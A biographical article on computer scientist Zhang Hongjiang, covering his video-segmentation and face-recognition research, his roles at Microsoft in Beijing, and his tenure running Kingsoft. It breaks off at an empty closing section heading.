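# Zhang Hongjiang's career: from video research and Microsoft to Kingsoft and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

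## Studies in China and Denmark, and video research in Singapore and at HP Labs (1982–1999)

Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江), who publishes in English as HongJiang Zhang, is a Chinese computer scientist and executive. He did early research in Singapore and California on searching video by its content, worked for Microsoft in Beijing from 1999 to 2011, and then ran the Chinese software group Kingsoft until 2016. After that he became an investor and the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, and he has since called for limits on dangerous AI.

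Zhang earned a bachelor's degree in radio electronics from Zhengzhou University and a doctorate in electronic engineering from the Technical University of Denmark. The Chinese car maker XPeng, where he is a board member, dates the degrees to July 1982 and October 1991. *Video Parsing and Browsing Using Compressed Data* (Zhang, Low and Smoliar, 1995) includes a biographical note that dates his first degree to 1981 and lists both degrees as electrical engineering. XPeng's entry is more specific, giving a month and a narrower subject, so 1982 is more likely, though neither source is a university record.

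From 1992 to 1995 he worked at the Institute of Systems Science of the National University of Singapore. In 1995 he joined Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories (HP Labs) in Palo Alto, where he worked as a research manager, according to his author biography on the e-book service Everand. He left for Microsoft in 1999.

### Why video was hard to search

A digital video is a sequence of still pictures, or frames, usually 25 or 30 per second. In the early 1990s computers could store and play video, but finding a particular scene depended on descriptions that someone had typed in beforehand. In this work, known in the trade as logging, a person watched the footage and summarized it as structured text for a database. In 1995 Zhang and colleagues complained that logging was extremely tedious and that the resulting descriptions could be both inadequate and wrong.

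The alternative to typed labels was content-based retrieval, which finds images or video by what they show, such as colour, texture and motion. This was difficult because software could not identify what a picture showed. In *Content based video indexing and retrieval*, Smoliar and Zhang (1994) pointed out that the best editing systems of the day could easily manipulate frames and time codes but had no information about what a basketball is.

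Their group started with a more basic problem, how to divide a video into pieces worth indexing. The natural piece is the shot, a continuous run of frames from one camera take, which is roughly comparable to a sentence in a text. One shot can change to the next at a cut, between one frame and the next, or in a gradual transition over many frames. In a fade, the picture darkens to black or brightens from it. In a dissolve, the old shot dims while the new one brightens on top of it. In a wipe, the new picture pushes the old one off the screen.

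The obvious way to find a cut is to compare each frame with the next, pixel by pixel, and look for a large change. But when the camera pans, many pixels change even though the picture has only moved slightly sideways, as Koprinska and Carrato explain in their survey, *Temporal Video Segmentation*. A histogram avoids much of this problem because it counts how many pixels in a frame have each colour or grey level without recording where they are. A person walking across an unchanging room hardly alters it. Two quite different pictures with the same mix of colours will look identical to the computer, but Koprinska and Carrato consider this rare enough to accept.

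### The two-threshold method of 1993

The Japanese researchers Nagasaka and Tanaka compared histograms in 1991, before Zhang did. The method worked well on cuts but much less well on gradual transitions. *Automatic Partitioning of Full-Motion Video* (Zhang, Kankanhalli and Smoliar, 1993) mainly targeted gradual transitions.

Their first step was to make the histogram small. A full-colour pixel carries three intensities (red, green and blue) of eight bits each, which makes 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible colours. The group kept only the top two bits of each intensity. That leaves six bits, hence 64 possible colour codes, and the survey reports that 64 were accurate enough. If $H_i(j)$ is the number of pixels in frame $i$ that have colour code $j$, the difference between neighbouring frames is

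$$D(i,i+1)=\sum_{j=1}^{64}\left|H_i(j)-H_{i+1}(j)\right|$$

The program marks a cut wherever this sum exceeds a high threshold, $T_h$. Other researchers preferred a chi-squared test, which squares the differences, making the peak at a cut stand out more. The 1993 experiments, as Koprinska and Carrato recount them, showed that squaring also magnified the effect of moving cameras and objects. The test also took longer to compute, so there was no clear reason to use it instead of the plain sum.

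A fixed threshold would suit one film and fail on another. The 1993 work included a technique for setting the threshold, and two years later Zhang and colleagues gave a rule of thumb for a related measure, which was to set it about five standard deviations above the mean of all the frame differences in the video, so a quiet interview gets a lower threshold than a football match.

No single threshold can deal with a dissolve. The change from one frame to the next is larger than in ordinary footage but far smaller than at a cut. If the threshold comes down far enough to catch it, every passing car counts as a new shot. The 1993 method, which its inventors called twin-comparison, therefore adds a low threshold, $T_l$, and proceeds as follows:

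1. The program marks every difference above $T_h$ as a cut.
2. Where a difference lies above $T_l$ but below $T_h$, it marks the frame as $F_s$, the possible start of a gradual transition.
3. It compares $F_s$ directly with each later frame. This is the accumulated difference. Despite the name it is no running total: it measures how far the picture has travelled from where it stood at $F_s$.
4. When the difference between neighbours drops back below $T_l$, the program checks the accumulated difference. If that has climbed above $T_h$, the program records a gradual transition ending there. If it has not, the program drops $F_s$ and moves on.

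The fourth step would discard some real transitions because neighbouring frames barely differ in the middle of them. A tolerance value prevented this by allowing a set number of low-difference frames before the program rejected a candidate.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that each frame has 1,000 pixels and only three colour codes: dark, middle and light. The high threshold is 700, the low one 120, and ordinary flicker within a shot produces differences of about 40. A dark shot dissolves into a light one between frames 10 and 15. (A real dissolve blends colours less evenly than this.)

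| Frame | Dark / middle / light pixels | Difference from previous frame | Difference from frame 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 700 / 200 / 100 | 40 | – |
| 11 | 600 / 200 / 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 12 | 500 / 200 / 300 | 200 | 400 |
| 13 | 400 / 200 / 400 | 200 | 600 |
| 14 | 300 / 200 / 500 | 200 | 800 |
| 15 | 200 / 200 / 600 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 16 | 200 / 220 / 580 | 40 | 1,000 |

A straight cut between the two shots would have scored 1,000 and crossed the high threshold. The dissolve never scores more than 200 between neighbouring frames, so a program with only the high threshold would treat the two shots as one. With both thresholds, the program marks frame 10 as a candidate when the difference reaches 200 at frame 11, and starts measuring the accumulated difference from there. At frame 16 the neighbouring frames match again, the accumulated difference is 1,000, and the program records a transition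 that ended at frame 15. If somebody had walked past a lamp instead, the difference between neighbouring frames might have reached 200 for a frame or two, but the accumulated difference would have stayed well below 700 and the program would have dropped the candidate.

A slow pan from a dark wall to a bright window, on the other hand, could produce exactly the numbers in the table. The abstract of *Automatic partitioning of full-motion video* accordingly gives the last word to a motion analysis, which determines whether an actual transition has occurred. The analysis uses motion vectors, small arrows that record where each block of the picture has moved between two frames. Zhang and colleagues spelled out the tests in their 1995 version. In a pan or a tilt, nearly all the arrows point the same way. If $\theta_k$ is the direction of arrow $k$ and $\theta_m$ the most common direction, the program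 declares a pan or tilt when

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\theta_k-\theta_m\right|\le T_p$$

where $N$ is the number of arrows in the frame and $T_p$ a further threshold. In a zoom the arrows spread out from a centre or run towards it, so the arrows at the top and bottom of the frame have opposite vertical directions. For each column of blocks the program checks whether

$$\left|v_{top}-v_{bottom}\right|>\max\left(\left|v_{top}\right|,\left|v_{bottom}\right|\right)$$

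which holds only when the two vertical components have opposite signs. It runs the same check on the horizontal components at the left and right edges, and declares a zoom if enough of the checks come out positive.

A crowd running to the left produces the same motion vectors as a camera panning to the right. To tell them apart, the 1995 version splits the frame into large blocks and detects a pan only if the main direction of motion is the same in all of them. A moving object that fills most of the frame still causes a false detection.

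According to Koprinska and Carrato, Boreczky and Rowe compared several techniques on real video and found the twin-comparison method simple and very effective. But Cheong (2000), at the same Singapore university, wrote in *Scene-Based Shot Change Detection and Comparative Evaluation* that past approaches still tended to confuse gradual transitions with smooth camera movement, partly because nobody had dealt with camera motion in a fundamental enough way. His own method started from a physical constraint on motion in images.

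### Compressed video

By the mid-1990s, more and more video was compressed, and the 1993 method required every frame to be decompressed into pixels first. In 1995, Zhang and colleagues set out to find shots directly in the compressed data.

They worked with MPEG, the main standard for compressed video. An MPEG file stores some frames, called I frames, as complete still pictures. The encoder divides each I frame into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and turns each block into 64 numbers, called discrete cosine transform (DCT) coefficients, which describe its pattern of light and dark. The frames in between hold mostly motion vectors, which are instructions for building the picture by shifting blocks from frames before or after it. A change of shot can be detected from both kinds of data.

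For the I frames, the group compared the coefficients of each block with those of the same block in a later I frame. If $c_{l,k}(i)$ is coefficient $k$ of block $l$ in frame $i$, and the two frames are $\varphi$ frames apart, the change in the block is

$$\mathrm{Diff}_l=\frac{1}{64}\sum_{k=1}^{64}\frac{\left|c_{l,k}(i)-c_{l,k}(i+\varphi)\right|}{\max\left[c_{l,k}(i),\,c_{l,k}(i+\varphi)\right]}\times 100\%$$

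A block counts as changed when this figure passes one threshold, and the program marks a boundary when the percentage of changed blocks passes another. The method is fast because I frames are a small part of the file, but they were six frames apart in the test video, and a fast pan can change many blocks in that time.

The test on the in-between frames counts the valid motion vectors in each frame, and a count near zero marks a cut. When an encoder cannot build a block from neighbouring frames, it stores the block directly instead of using motion vectors. At a cut this happens to many or all of the blocks, because the new shot has little or nothing in common with the old one. The test misses dissolves, because the encoder can still match many blocks while one shot fades into the other. It can also mistake motionless stretches for cuts.

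The hybrid method ran both tests and used each to correct the other. It also used the two-threshold rule for gradual transitions and the pan and zoom tests. To save time, it first compared frames that were far apart, then compared frames more closely only where something had changed. The trial used a clip of about 80 seconds from a documentary on engineering at the university. The clip had 25 shots, joined by 17 cuts and 7 gradual transitions, and four of the shots contained pans.

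| Method | Cuts found (of 17) | False cuts | Gradual transitions found (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier DCT method, by Arman and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| Block comparison of DCT coefficients | 17 | 4 | 4 |
| Motion-vector count | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Hybrid | 17 | 0 | 7 |

The hybrid also found all four pans. This perfect score shows that the parts work together, but it came from one short clip, and the group could adjust the thresholds to that clip, so it doesn't predict the error rate on other footage. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. For the two DCT methods, the gradual transitions found and missed add up to eight, one more than the clip contained. The results list no false alarms for the motion-vector count, although the text describes two.

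### Key frames and browsing

Once a program has located the shots in a video, it can represent each one by one or more still pictures, or key frames. Other researchers had already proposed key frames, but mostly without a way to choose them automatically. Zhang and colleagues chose them by reusing the logic of the accumulated difference. The first frame of a shot becomes a key frame, and the program compares later frames with it until one differs enough to become the next. A static interview yields one key frame, while a long pan yields several, and the user can get more or fewer by changing the thresholds.

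The group built two viewers on top of this. One worked like a video recorder with an extra fast-forward mode that played only key frames. Half an hour of stock footage yielded about 200 key frames, which took under seven seconds to play at 30 frames a second. The other viewer laid the video out like slides on a light table. Five pictures represented the whole video, each covering an equal number of shots, and the user could open one to see the shots beneath it, and so on down to single frames. This viewer was inspired by an earlier tool, the Hierarchical Video Magnifier, but followed the actual shots. Users could also base visual queries on key frames, or browse them without storing the video if they were short of disk space.

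Zhang returned to the problem with Alan Hanjalic in *An Integrated Scheme for Automated Video Abstraction Based on Unsupervised Cluster-Validity Analysis* (1999), which dropped the frame-after-frame comparison. Their program sorts all the frames of a video into clusters of similar pictures, trying several groupings and using a statistical check to pick the most suitable. It then draws key frames and short previews from the clusters, which removes much of the repetition.

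While at HP Labs, Zhang also published a review of content-based retrieval with Philippe Aigrain and Dragutin Petkovic in 1996. In his own papers from the period, he was fairly open about the methods' limits. They could find shot boundaries and describe camera movement, but they did not distinguish a camera turning on its stand from one travelling sideways. The 1995 group had not yet studied mixed effects, such as a fade that overlaps with a wipe. Most importantly, the methods measured only colour, pattern and motion. A search could return shots that looked like a given key frame, but a person still had to judge whether they contained a basketball.

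### Shot detection in 2025 and 2026

Dividing video into shots is still a routine first step, now often in preparing training data for AI models that generate or describe video. Neural networks have mostly replaced hand-made difference formulas for this task. A common choice is TransNetV2, by Souček and Lokoč, which learns from examples to detect shot boundaries.

*CineTrans* (2025), a project on generating video with film-style transitions, first split videos into shots with PySceneDetect, a light program that needs only an ordinary processor. It then used TransNetV2 to look for gradual transitions that PySceneDetect had missed. TransNetV2 has one output for cuts and another that estimates the chance that each frame lies inside a transition. *CineTrans* discarded frames that scored high on the second output. Zhang's group had wanted to find the start and end of each transition for much the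 same reason, to keep mixed frames out of the analysis of clean shots.

Thresholds are also still in use. *Kairos* (2026), a dataset for models that combine video and language, applies a threshold of 0.5 to TransNetV2's boundary scores, which slightly favours too many boundaries over too few. A false boundary adds one superfluous reference picture, whereas a missed one merges two unrelated shots and spoils every question that depends on the difference between them. *PERSIST* (2026), a newer detector, likewise gives each frame a score between 0 and 1, then thresholds and groups the scores to obtain the shots.

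The methods still differ most on gradual transitions. The video company HeyGen's *Technical reports* compare its detector, TransVLM, with AutoShot, an earlier specialised network, by F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections. TransVLM scores 78.3% and AutoShot 75.1% on public videos, but on artificial test videos full of complex gradual transitions, TransVLM scores 89.5% and AutoShot 29.9%.

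## Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and development group, and the honours for his research (1999–2011)

In 1998 Microsoft opened a basic research laboratory in Beijing called Microsoft Research China, later renamed Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA). Its first head was Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist known for his work on speech recognition. Ya-Qin Zhang was managing director from 2000 to 2004, according to his biography, *Ya-Qin Zhang*, on the website of the internet conference APRICOT.

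HongJiang Zhang moved from HP Labs to Microsoft's Beijing laboratory in 1999. His biographies usually call him a founding member of the laboratory, and the unofficial website labindex, in *Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江)*, says he co-founded it in 1998. But according to the author note in *Face Recognition Using Laplacianfaces* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2005), which he co-wrote, he joined Microsoft Research in 1999, so "founding member" probably means that he was one of the early staff.

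Zhang rose to assistant managing director, or deputy managing director in some accounts. The IEEE Computer Society's profile, *Hong-Jiang Zhang*, lists four areas under him: media computing (images, sound and video), data mining and web search, natural language, and distributed systems (programs that run across many machines). He was responsible for the research and for moving its results into Microsoft's products. He also kept publishing, nearly always with several co-authors.

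### Video summaries based on viewers' attention

Zhang's earlier programs chose key frames where the picture changed, whether or not anything important was happening. A good summary would show the important moments, but finding them seemed to require software that understood the video, which nobody had.

Ma, Lu and colleagues (2002), in *A user attention model for video summarization*, got around this by estimating how strongly each moment would attract a viewer. Movement, faces, camera work and sound all attract attention, and a program can measure them without knowing what the scene is about. (This is not the "attention" of today's language models, which is a set of learned weights inside a neural network.) Microsoft's patent on the model, *Systems and methods for generating a comprehensive user attention model*, gives the central formula:

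$$A=w_vM_v+w_aM_a+w_lM_l$$

$A$ is the attention at a given moment. $M_v$, $M_a$ and $M_l$ are scores between 0 and 1 for what the viewer sees, hears and reads or understands as speech, and the three $w$ are weights. The visual score has its own formula:

$$M_v=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{p}w_iM_i\right)\times\left(M_{cm}\right)^{S_{cm}}$$

The sum adds separate scores for things like motion and faces. $M_{cm}$, a score for camera work between 0 and 2, multiplies the rest because directors use the camera to guide the viewer's attention. A slow zoom towards a face, for example, makes the face more important. When $S_{cm}$ is 0, the multiplier becomes 1 and has no effect, and higher values of $S_{cm}$ make it stronger. The sound score has a similar multiplier for striking sounds. The language score is a plain weighted sum, drawn from captions, on-screen text and speech recognition.

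A football match can serve as an example, with made-up numbers and weights of 0.5 for vision, 0.3 for sound and 0.2 for language. At a goal, the players' movement scores 0.6 and a zoom multiplies it by 1.5, giving a vision score of 0.9. The crowd brings the sound score to 0.9 as well, and the commentator's words score 0.1. Total attention is 0.45 + 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.74. During a break in play, the total is 0.18, because vision and sound are at 0.2 and language is still at 0.1.

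The motion score uses the same raw material as Zhang's work on compressed video, the motion vectors in an MPEG file. The program takes three measurements for each block of the picture. Intensity is the length of the block's arrow divided by the longest arrow in the frame. Spatial coherence measures whether neighbouring arrows agree:

$$C_s=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}p_s(t)\log p_s(t)$$

Here $p_s(t)$ is the share of nearby arrows that point in direction $t$. The result is zero when the arrows all point the same way, which probably means they belong to one moving object, and it rises as their directions scatter. Temporal coherence applies the same formula to a block over successive frames. *Systems and methods for generating a motion attention model* (Ma and Zhang, 2006) combines the three into a map of each frame in which bright areas should attract the eye. The frame's motion score is the total brightness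 of those areas.

The summary comes from the peaks in the curve of $A$ over time. A related patent application, *Systems and methods for generating a video summary* (2004), describes using the model to pick key frames without first finding the shot boundaries, which reverses the order of Zhang's earlier work. The program then uses the key frames to build a storyboard and select short clips with their sound.

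The group tried the summaries on viewers and found the results promising. In a later version of the work, *User Attention Model based Video Summarization* (Ma, Hua and colleagues, 2004), they called the approach an effective alternative to analysing what a video means. But viewers can like a summary even if the attention curve behind it doesn't follow their own attention closely. The weights were a matter of preference, and the user or the program could adjust them. *Video Summarization with Attention-Based Encoder-Decoder Networks* (2017) describes such models as effective but says that one feature reflects attention poorly, and that combining several does not guarantee that the result reflects the user's interests. For example, a viewer might want to see a break in play because it contains the injury that decided the match.

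Zhang is listed third of four authors on the 2002 paper and last of four on the 2004 paper, but neither position is strong evidence of who had the idea. The patent on the motion score is better evidence, because it names only Yu-Fei Ma and Zhang as inventors, and US law requires a named inventor to have contributed to the invention itself. The two had also published a paper on perceived motion in 2001, which supplied the measure of spatial coherence. Zhang therefore very likely contributed directly to the motion component, though his share in the rest is unclear.

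### Recognising faces with Laplacianfaces

The 2005 paper is about recognising a person from a photograph. A greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 1,024 brightness values, so a computer can treat it as a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. A change of lighting can move that point further than a change of person, so matching a new photo to the nearest known one can identify the wrong person. Recognition methods therefore first reduce the 1,024 values to a few dozen numbers that are more useful for identifying the person.

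The two standard methods at the time were Eigenfaces and Fisherfaces. Eigenfaces keeps the directions in which the photos vary most, even if the variation comes from lighting. Fisherfaces uses the names attached to the training photos to find directions that separate different people and keep each person's photos together. Zhang and his colleagues argued that both methods capture the overall spread of the photos but not their local structure. If someone slowly turns their head, the photos form a curve in the space of possible images, because only the angle of the head changes. The method should keep neighbouring photos on that curve close together.

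For each direction $w$, photo $x_i$ gets a new coordinate $y_i=w^Tx_i$, and the program looks for the direction that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}(y_i-y_j)^2S_{ij}$$

The weight $S_{ij}$ is $e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/t}$, where $t$ is a constant, if either photo is among the other's nearest neighbours, and 0 otherwise. Suppose two neighbouring photos have a weight of 0.9. Putting them 2 units apart adds 0.9 × 2² = 3.6 to the sum, and putting them 10 units apart adds 90. Two photos that aren't neighbours add nothing to the sum, however far apart they are.

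The program could bring the sum to zero by shrinking every coordinate to nothing, so a side condition fixes the overall scale. The problem then becomes a standard one in linear algebra:

$$XLX^Tw=\lambda XDX^Tw$$

The columns of $X$ are the photos. $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the total weight of each photo's links, and $L=D-S$ is the Laplacian matrix. The solutions with the smallest $\lambda$ are the directions to keep. Each can be displayed as a picture, hence the name Laplacianfaces. Before solving the equation, the program runs the Eigenfaces calculation and keeps 98% of the information, because the equation breaks down when there are fewer photos than pixels.

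The group tested the three methods on three collections of photos. One came from Yale, one (PIE) from Carnegie Mellon University, and one from MSRA itself. These are the shares of test photos that each method got wrong:

| Collection | People | Training and test photos | Eigenfaces | Fisherfaces | Laplacianfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 15 | 90 and 75 | 25.3% | 20.0% | 11.3% |
| PIE | 68 | 5,780 and 5,780 | 20.6% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
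| MSRA | 12 | One session for each, with 64 to 80 photos per person | 35.4% | 26.5% | 8.2% |

Laplacianfaces had the lowest error rate in every test, even though, unlike Fisherfaces, it doesn't use the names to find its directions. On the MSRA collection, its error rate fell from 26% with a tenth of the training photos to 8% with all of them, while that of Eigenfaces fell from 46% to 35%.

The size of the advantage is less certain. On PIE, by far the largest test, Laplacianfaces beat Fisherfaces by about one percentage point. The widest gap came from the laboratory's own photos of 12 people, all facing the camera. The Yale test had only 75 photos, so an error rate of 11.3% would mean about eight and a half mistakes. The figure is presumably an average of several runs, although the paper describes only one. The group also reported each method's results using the number of dimensions that performed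 best on the test. This favours Laplacianfaces and Eigenfaces, because Fisherfaces can use at most one dimension fewer than there are people.

The paper also shows theoretically that all three methods follow from one principle applied to different networks of links between photos. Linking every photo equally to every other leads to Eigenfaces, and linking photos of the same person leads to Fisherfaces. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2007), including Zhang, also treated the underlying techniques together.

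Zhang is the last of the five authors, a position that in computer science often goes to the group's senior member. Xiaofei He and Partha Niyogi, both at the University of Chicago, had published the core mathematics in 2003 as Locality Preserving Projections. MSRA provided one of the photo collections, and the software that found and aligned the faces came from two 2003 papers that Zhang co-wrote. He therefore probably contributed to the face-processing work and brought the group together.

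### From research to products

By the time the Laplacianfaces paper came out in March 2005, Zhang was managing director of the Advanced Technology Center (ATC), the Microsoft unit in Beijing that turned research into products. This comes from the paper's author note, which mistakenly swaps the years of his two degrees. His papers still listed an MSRA address in January 2007, so the addresses can't be used to date the move.

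The ATC worked on web services, mobile software, office communications, games, servers and programming tools. Zhang later also became chief technology officer of Microsoft's China Research and Development Group, which most of his biographies call by its other name, the Asia-Pacific R&D Group (ARD). The group combined Microsoft's research and product development in the region. An IEEE Computer Society profile from around 2010 lists him as holding both posts. As chief technology officer, he helped set the group's research and development agenda, which included products for China and identifying what emerging markets needed.

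Ya-Qin Zhang led the ARD, which APRICOT calls Microsoft's largest research and development centre outside the United States, with more than 3,000 engineers and scientists. That number covers the whole organisation, including MSRA, not a staff reporting to HongJiang Zhang. He also sat on the executive committee of Microsoft (China), which set the company's strategy for the region, according to *Hongjiang Zhang*, a biography published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

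Zhang most likely became chief technology officer between 2005 and 2010. One company biography dates the title to 1999, but this can't be right, because he spent his first years at Microsoft in the laboratory, and the 2005 note lists him as head of the ATC without mentioning the other title. He left for Kingsoft in 2011.

His influence on Microsoft's products is harder to check than his research, because the biographies call that influence significant without naming any products.

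### Fellowships and awards

Most of the honours came late in his time at Microsoft or after it.

| Year | Honour | Awarded by | What it recognises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Fellow | IEEE, the engineers' professional body | Media computing, and leadership in analysing, retrieving and browsing visual media by content |
| 2007 | Fellow | Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Achievements in computing |
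| 2007 | Gold Ox Award | *Program Magazine*, China | China's software people of the year |
| 2008 | Asian American Engineer of the Year | Chinese Institute of Engineers/USA | Achievements of Asian American engineers |
| 2010 | Technical Achievement Award | IEEE Computer Society | "pioneering contributions to Multimedia Content Analysis Systems" |
| 2010 | Distinguished Scientist | Microsoft | Senior scientific standing in the company |
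| 2012 | Outstanding Technical Achievement Award | ACM's multimedia group (SIGMM) | Technical work in multimedia |
| 2022 | International member | US National Academy of Engineering | Technical contributions and leadership in multimedia computing |

The year of his IEEE fellowship comes from labindex, a weak source, but the Laplacianfaces paper from early 2005 already has "Fellow, IEEE" after his name.

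Fellow is the highest grade of membership in both the IEEE and the ACM, and only a small minority of members reach it. These two fellowships and his election to the academy are the strongest outside judgements of his work, because specialists in the field make them. The Microsoft title, by contrast, came from his own employer. *HongJiang Zhang*, a biography from the venture capital firm Source Code Capital, calls him one of Microsoft's 10 Distinguished Scientists. Another *HongJiang Zhang*, from Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, calls him one of the first ten, which is safer because it stays true if Microsoft appoints more.

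The IEEE and academy citations are all for multimedia, and the two from the IEEE mention content analysis, which he had worked on in Singapore and at HP Labs before continuing it in Beijing. None mentions web search, natural language or the ATC's products.

### Why the patent and paper counts differ

The published counts of Zhang's papers mostly rise with time. The 2005 note credits him with more than 300, the IEEE Computer Society's profile with over 350, and later biographies with over 400. Three hundred papers between 1992 and 2005 is nearly one every two weeks, which is only possible for someone who leads or advises many teams.

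The patent counts are harder to reconcile because the biographies count different things:

- The 2005 note has more than 50, but includes applications that were still pending.
- The IEEE Computer Society has over 60 and labindex 62, in both cases US patents only.
- Source Code Capital has over 150, and includes patents from other countries.
- ITU has close to 200, also worldwide.

A company can get a separate patent for the same invention in each country where it applies, so the counts of 62 patents in the United States and over 150 worldwide can both be correct. Another figure, 102, could be a later American count or an earlier worldwide one. The ITU biography's figure is harder to reconcile with these because it is higher than Source Code Capital's, although the ITU biography is probably older, since it leaves out his election to the academy in 2022. The ITU figure may include applications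 as well as granted patents.

Even within one country, the number of patents can differ from the number of inventions. Microsoft filed separate applications for the whole attention model, the motion score, video summaries and automatic editing. The motion score has two US patents with the same abstract, the one from 2006 and *Generating a motion attention model*. Google's patent database lists the application on video summaries as abandoned, so it would count as an application but not as a patent.

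Citation figures also depend on the date and the database. ITU gives Zhang an h-index of 112, meaning that 112 of his papers have at least 112 citations each. Labindex gives him an h-index of 132 and about 76,700 citations in all. These figures give him full credit for every paper he co-wrote, including Laplacianfaces.

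## Running Kingsoft, then investing and sitting on company boards (from 2011)

Zhang left Microsoft in October 2011 to become chief executive of Kingsoft, a Chinese software group listed in Hong Kong. Kingsoft made online role-playing games, computer security programs and WPS, an office suite that competes with Microsoft Office. Games brought in 68% of its revenue that year, according to Kingsoft's *Annual Report 2011*.

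Kingsoft was profitable but had stopped growing. Its revenue of RMB 1,020.5 million in 2011 was slightly lower than in 2009. In the third quarter of 2011, the average number of people playing its games at the busiest time of day was 21% lower than a year earlier. The security business had also begun giving its software away, which reduced its revenue at first. But the company had almost RMB 2 billion in cash and made an operating profit of RMB 331.5 million in 2011, so it could afford to try something new.

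Kingsoft (2011) announced on 5 July 2011 that Pak Kwan Kau had resigned as chairman that day and recommended Lei Jun to replace him. Lei had joined the company in 1992, run it from 1998 to 2007, and co-founded the phone maker Xiaomi. He wanted Kingsoft to move into mobile software and cloud services, which provide storage and computing power over the internet. Kau also planned to step down as chief executive within six months, and both men agreed to help find a successor. The internet group Tencent became a strategic shareholder in July 2011.

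Kingsoft gave only a general reason for choosing a research executive. In the third-quarter results, Lei said he wanted the new management team to focus on long-term strategy and on greatly expanding the business (Kingsoft, 2011). Zhang's background fitted that aim, because cloud services need a lot of engineering before they earn much, and at Microsoft he had run a unit that turned research into products. Kingsoft's annual report also credited his leadership with building up Microsoft's whole development group in the region, which gave him too much credit, since Ya-Qin Zhang headed that group.

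Zhang's first results as chief executive showed a 12% fall in profit for a quarter that ended before he arrived. He attributed the fall partly to longer testing of new games and heavy spending on mobile applications.

### Mobile apps and Cheetah Mobile

Kingsoft's *Annual Report 2012* calls the new strategy "Three Plus One", meaning the three existing businesses plus the cloud. All three were also moving to phones. The mobile version of WPS had more than 11 million monthly users in 2012 and 65.5 million by December 2014.

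The security business changed most. It made its money from advertising instead of selling software, launched a web browser called Cheetah in June 2012, and later took the name Cheetah Mobile. According to Kingsoft's *Annual Report 2014* (2015), Cheetah Mobile's monthly mobile users rose from 46 million in March 2013 to 395 million in December 2014, when 69% of them were outside China. Clean Master, its app for clearing unneeded files from phones, had the most downloads of any tool on Google Play.

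Cheetah Mobile listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 8 May 2014. It remained a Kingsoft subsidiary, so its revenue still counted in full towards the group's total.

### Kingsoft Cloud and "All in Cloud"

Kingsoft set up Kingsoft Cloud in early 2012 by combining two of its file-storage services, Kuaipan and T Pan. Zhang ran both the subsidiary and the group. XPeng calls him the founder of Kingsoft Cloud, which is fair if it means he led the new business, but Lei had named the cloud a priority three months before Zhang joined Kingsoft.

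Xiaomi invested in Kingsoft Cloud in November 2012. The idea was that Xiaomi phone buyers would store their data with Kingsoft, so the service would grow with phone sales. Lei had a leading role in both companies, so the investment is weak evidence of what outsiders thought of the business.

In September 2014 Kingsoft sold the personal edition of Kuaipan, the cloud unit's first product, to concentrate on services for other companies. Customers uploaded an average of 258 terabytes a day in December 2014, up from 61 a year earlier. More than 90 games ran on Kingsoft's servers, including the hit mobile game *MU Miracle*. Xiaomi remained an important customer, and Kingsoft attributed much of the cloud unit's growth to Xiaomi's users.

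In December 2014 Kingsoft announced "All in Cloud", a plan to make "huge investments" in technology, recruitment, new markets and infrastructure, with the aim of becoming a leading cloud provider in China. Lei's statement in the annual report gives no budget figure and no timeframe beyond "the coming years".

The group was already spending heavily on its new businesses. Research and development costs rose 60% in 2014, and operating profit fell 25% to RMB 513.6 million. In Kingsoft's *Great Achievements in Mobile Transformation; Rapid and Accelerating Growth of Cloud Services* (2015), Zhang defended this as giving up short-term profit for greater gains later. He said the profit margin, excluding share-based pay, had dropped seven percentage points to 26%. Lei's statement put the fall at thirteen points, to 21%. Both figures can be right, because Lei used operating profit, while Zhang's figure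 matches the profit attributable to Kingsoft's shareholders, which included investment gains and interest. Lei's figure better shows the strategy's cost, since those gains and interest did not come from running the businesses.

Kingsoft also bought stakes in two other internet companies, Xunlei and 21Vianet. Kingsoft Cloud needed data centres and a cheap way to send large amounts of data to users. 21Vianet ran data centres, and Xunlei specialised in moving large files over the internet. Kingsoft's finance chief, Ng Yuk Keung, later said that the investments were part of the cloud strategy and that profit had not been their main purpose, according to the South China Morning Post's *Kingsoft reports 271m yuan annual loss*.

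### What the results show

Revenue grew about eightfold between 2011 and 2016, Zhang's last year. The table combines figures from the 2014 annual report with the 2016 results, which Kingsoft (2017) published after he left. The last column shows how much of the increase came from each business.

| RMB million | 2011 | 2014 | 2016 | Share of 2011–2016 increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online games | 689.5 | 1,252.8 | 2,545.7 | 26% |
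| Cheetah Mobile | 134.3 | 1,674.1 | 4,448.6 | 59% |
| Office software, cloud and other | 196.7 | 423.3 | 1,287.9 | 15% |
| Total revenue | 1,020.5 | 3,350.1 | 8,282.1 | 100% |
| Operating profit | 331.5 | 513.6 | 972.9 | – |

Cheetah Mobile supplied more than half of the revenue in 2016 and an even larger part of the growth. Without it, the group would have grown a little over fourfold, which is still fast. Operating profit only tripled, so Kingsoft kept about 12 fen of every yuan of revenue in 2016, compared with 32 in 2011. (There are 100 fen in a yuan.)

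The group also made a net loss of about RMB 271 million in 2016, after a profit of RMB 369 million the year before, mainly because it wrote down (lowered the accounting value of) its stakes in Xunlei and 21Vianet. Operating profit, which is calculated before such write-downs, rose 79%. In its press release, Kingsoft mentioned the write-downs as a one-off factor but did not mention the net loss.

The write-downs were separate from the daily business, as Zhang's successor, Zou Tao, said, but they reflected a real loss of value on investments that Kingsoft had made to support its main strategy. Ng said in 2017 that the company had no plans to reduce the two stakes.

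### How much of this was Zhang's work

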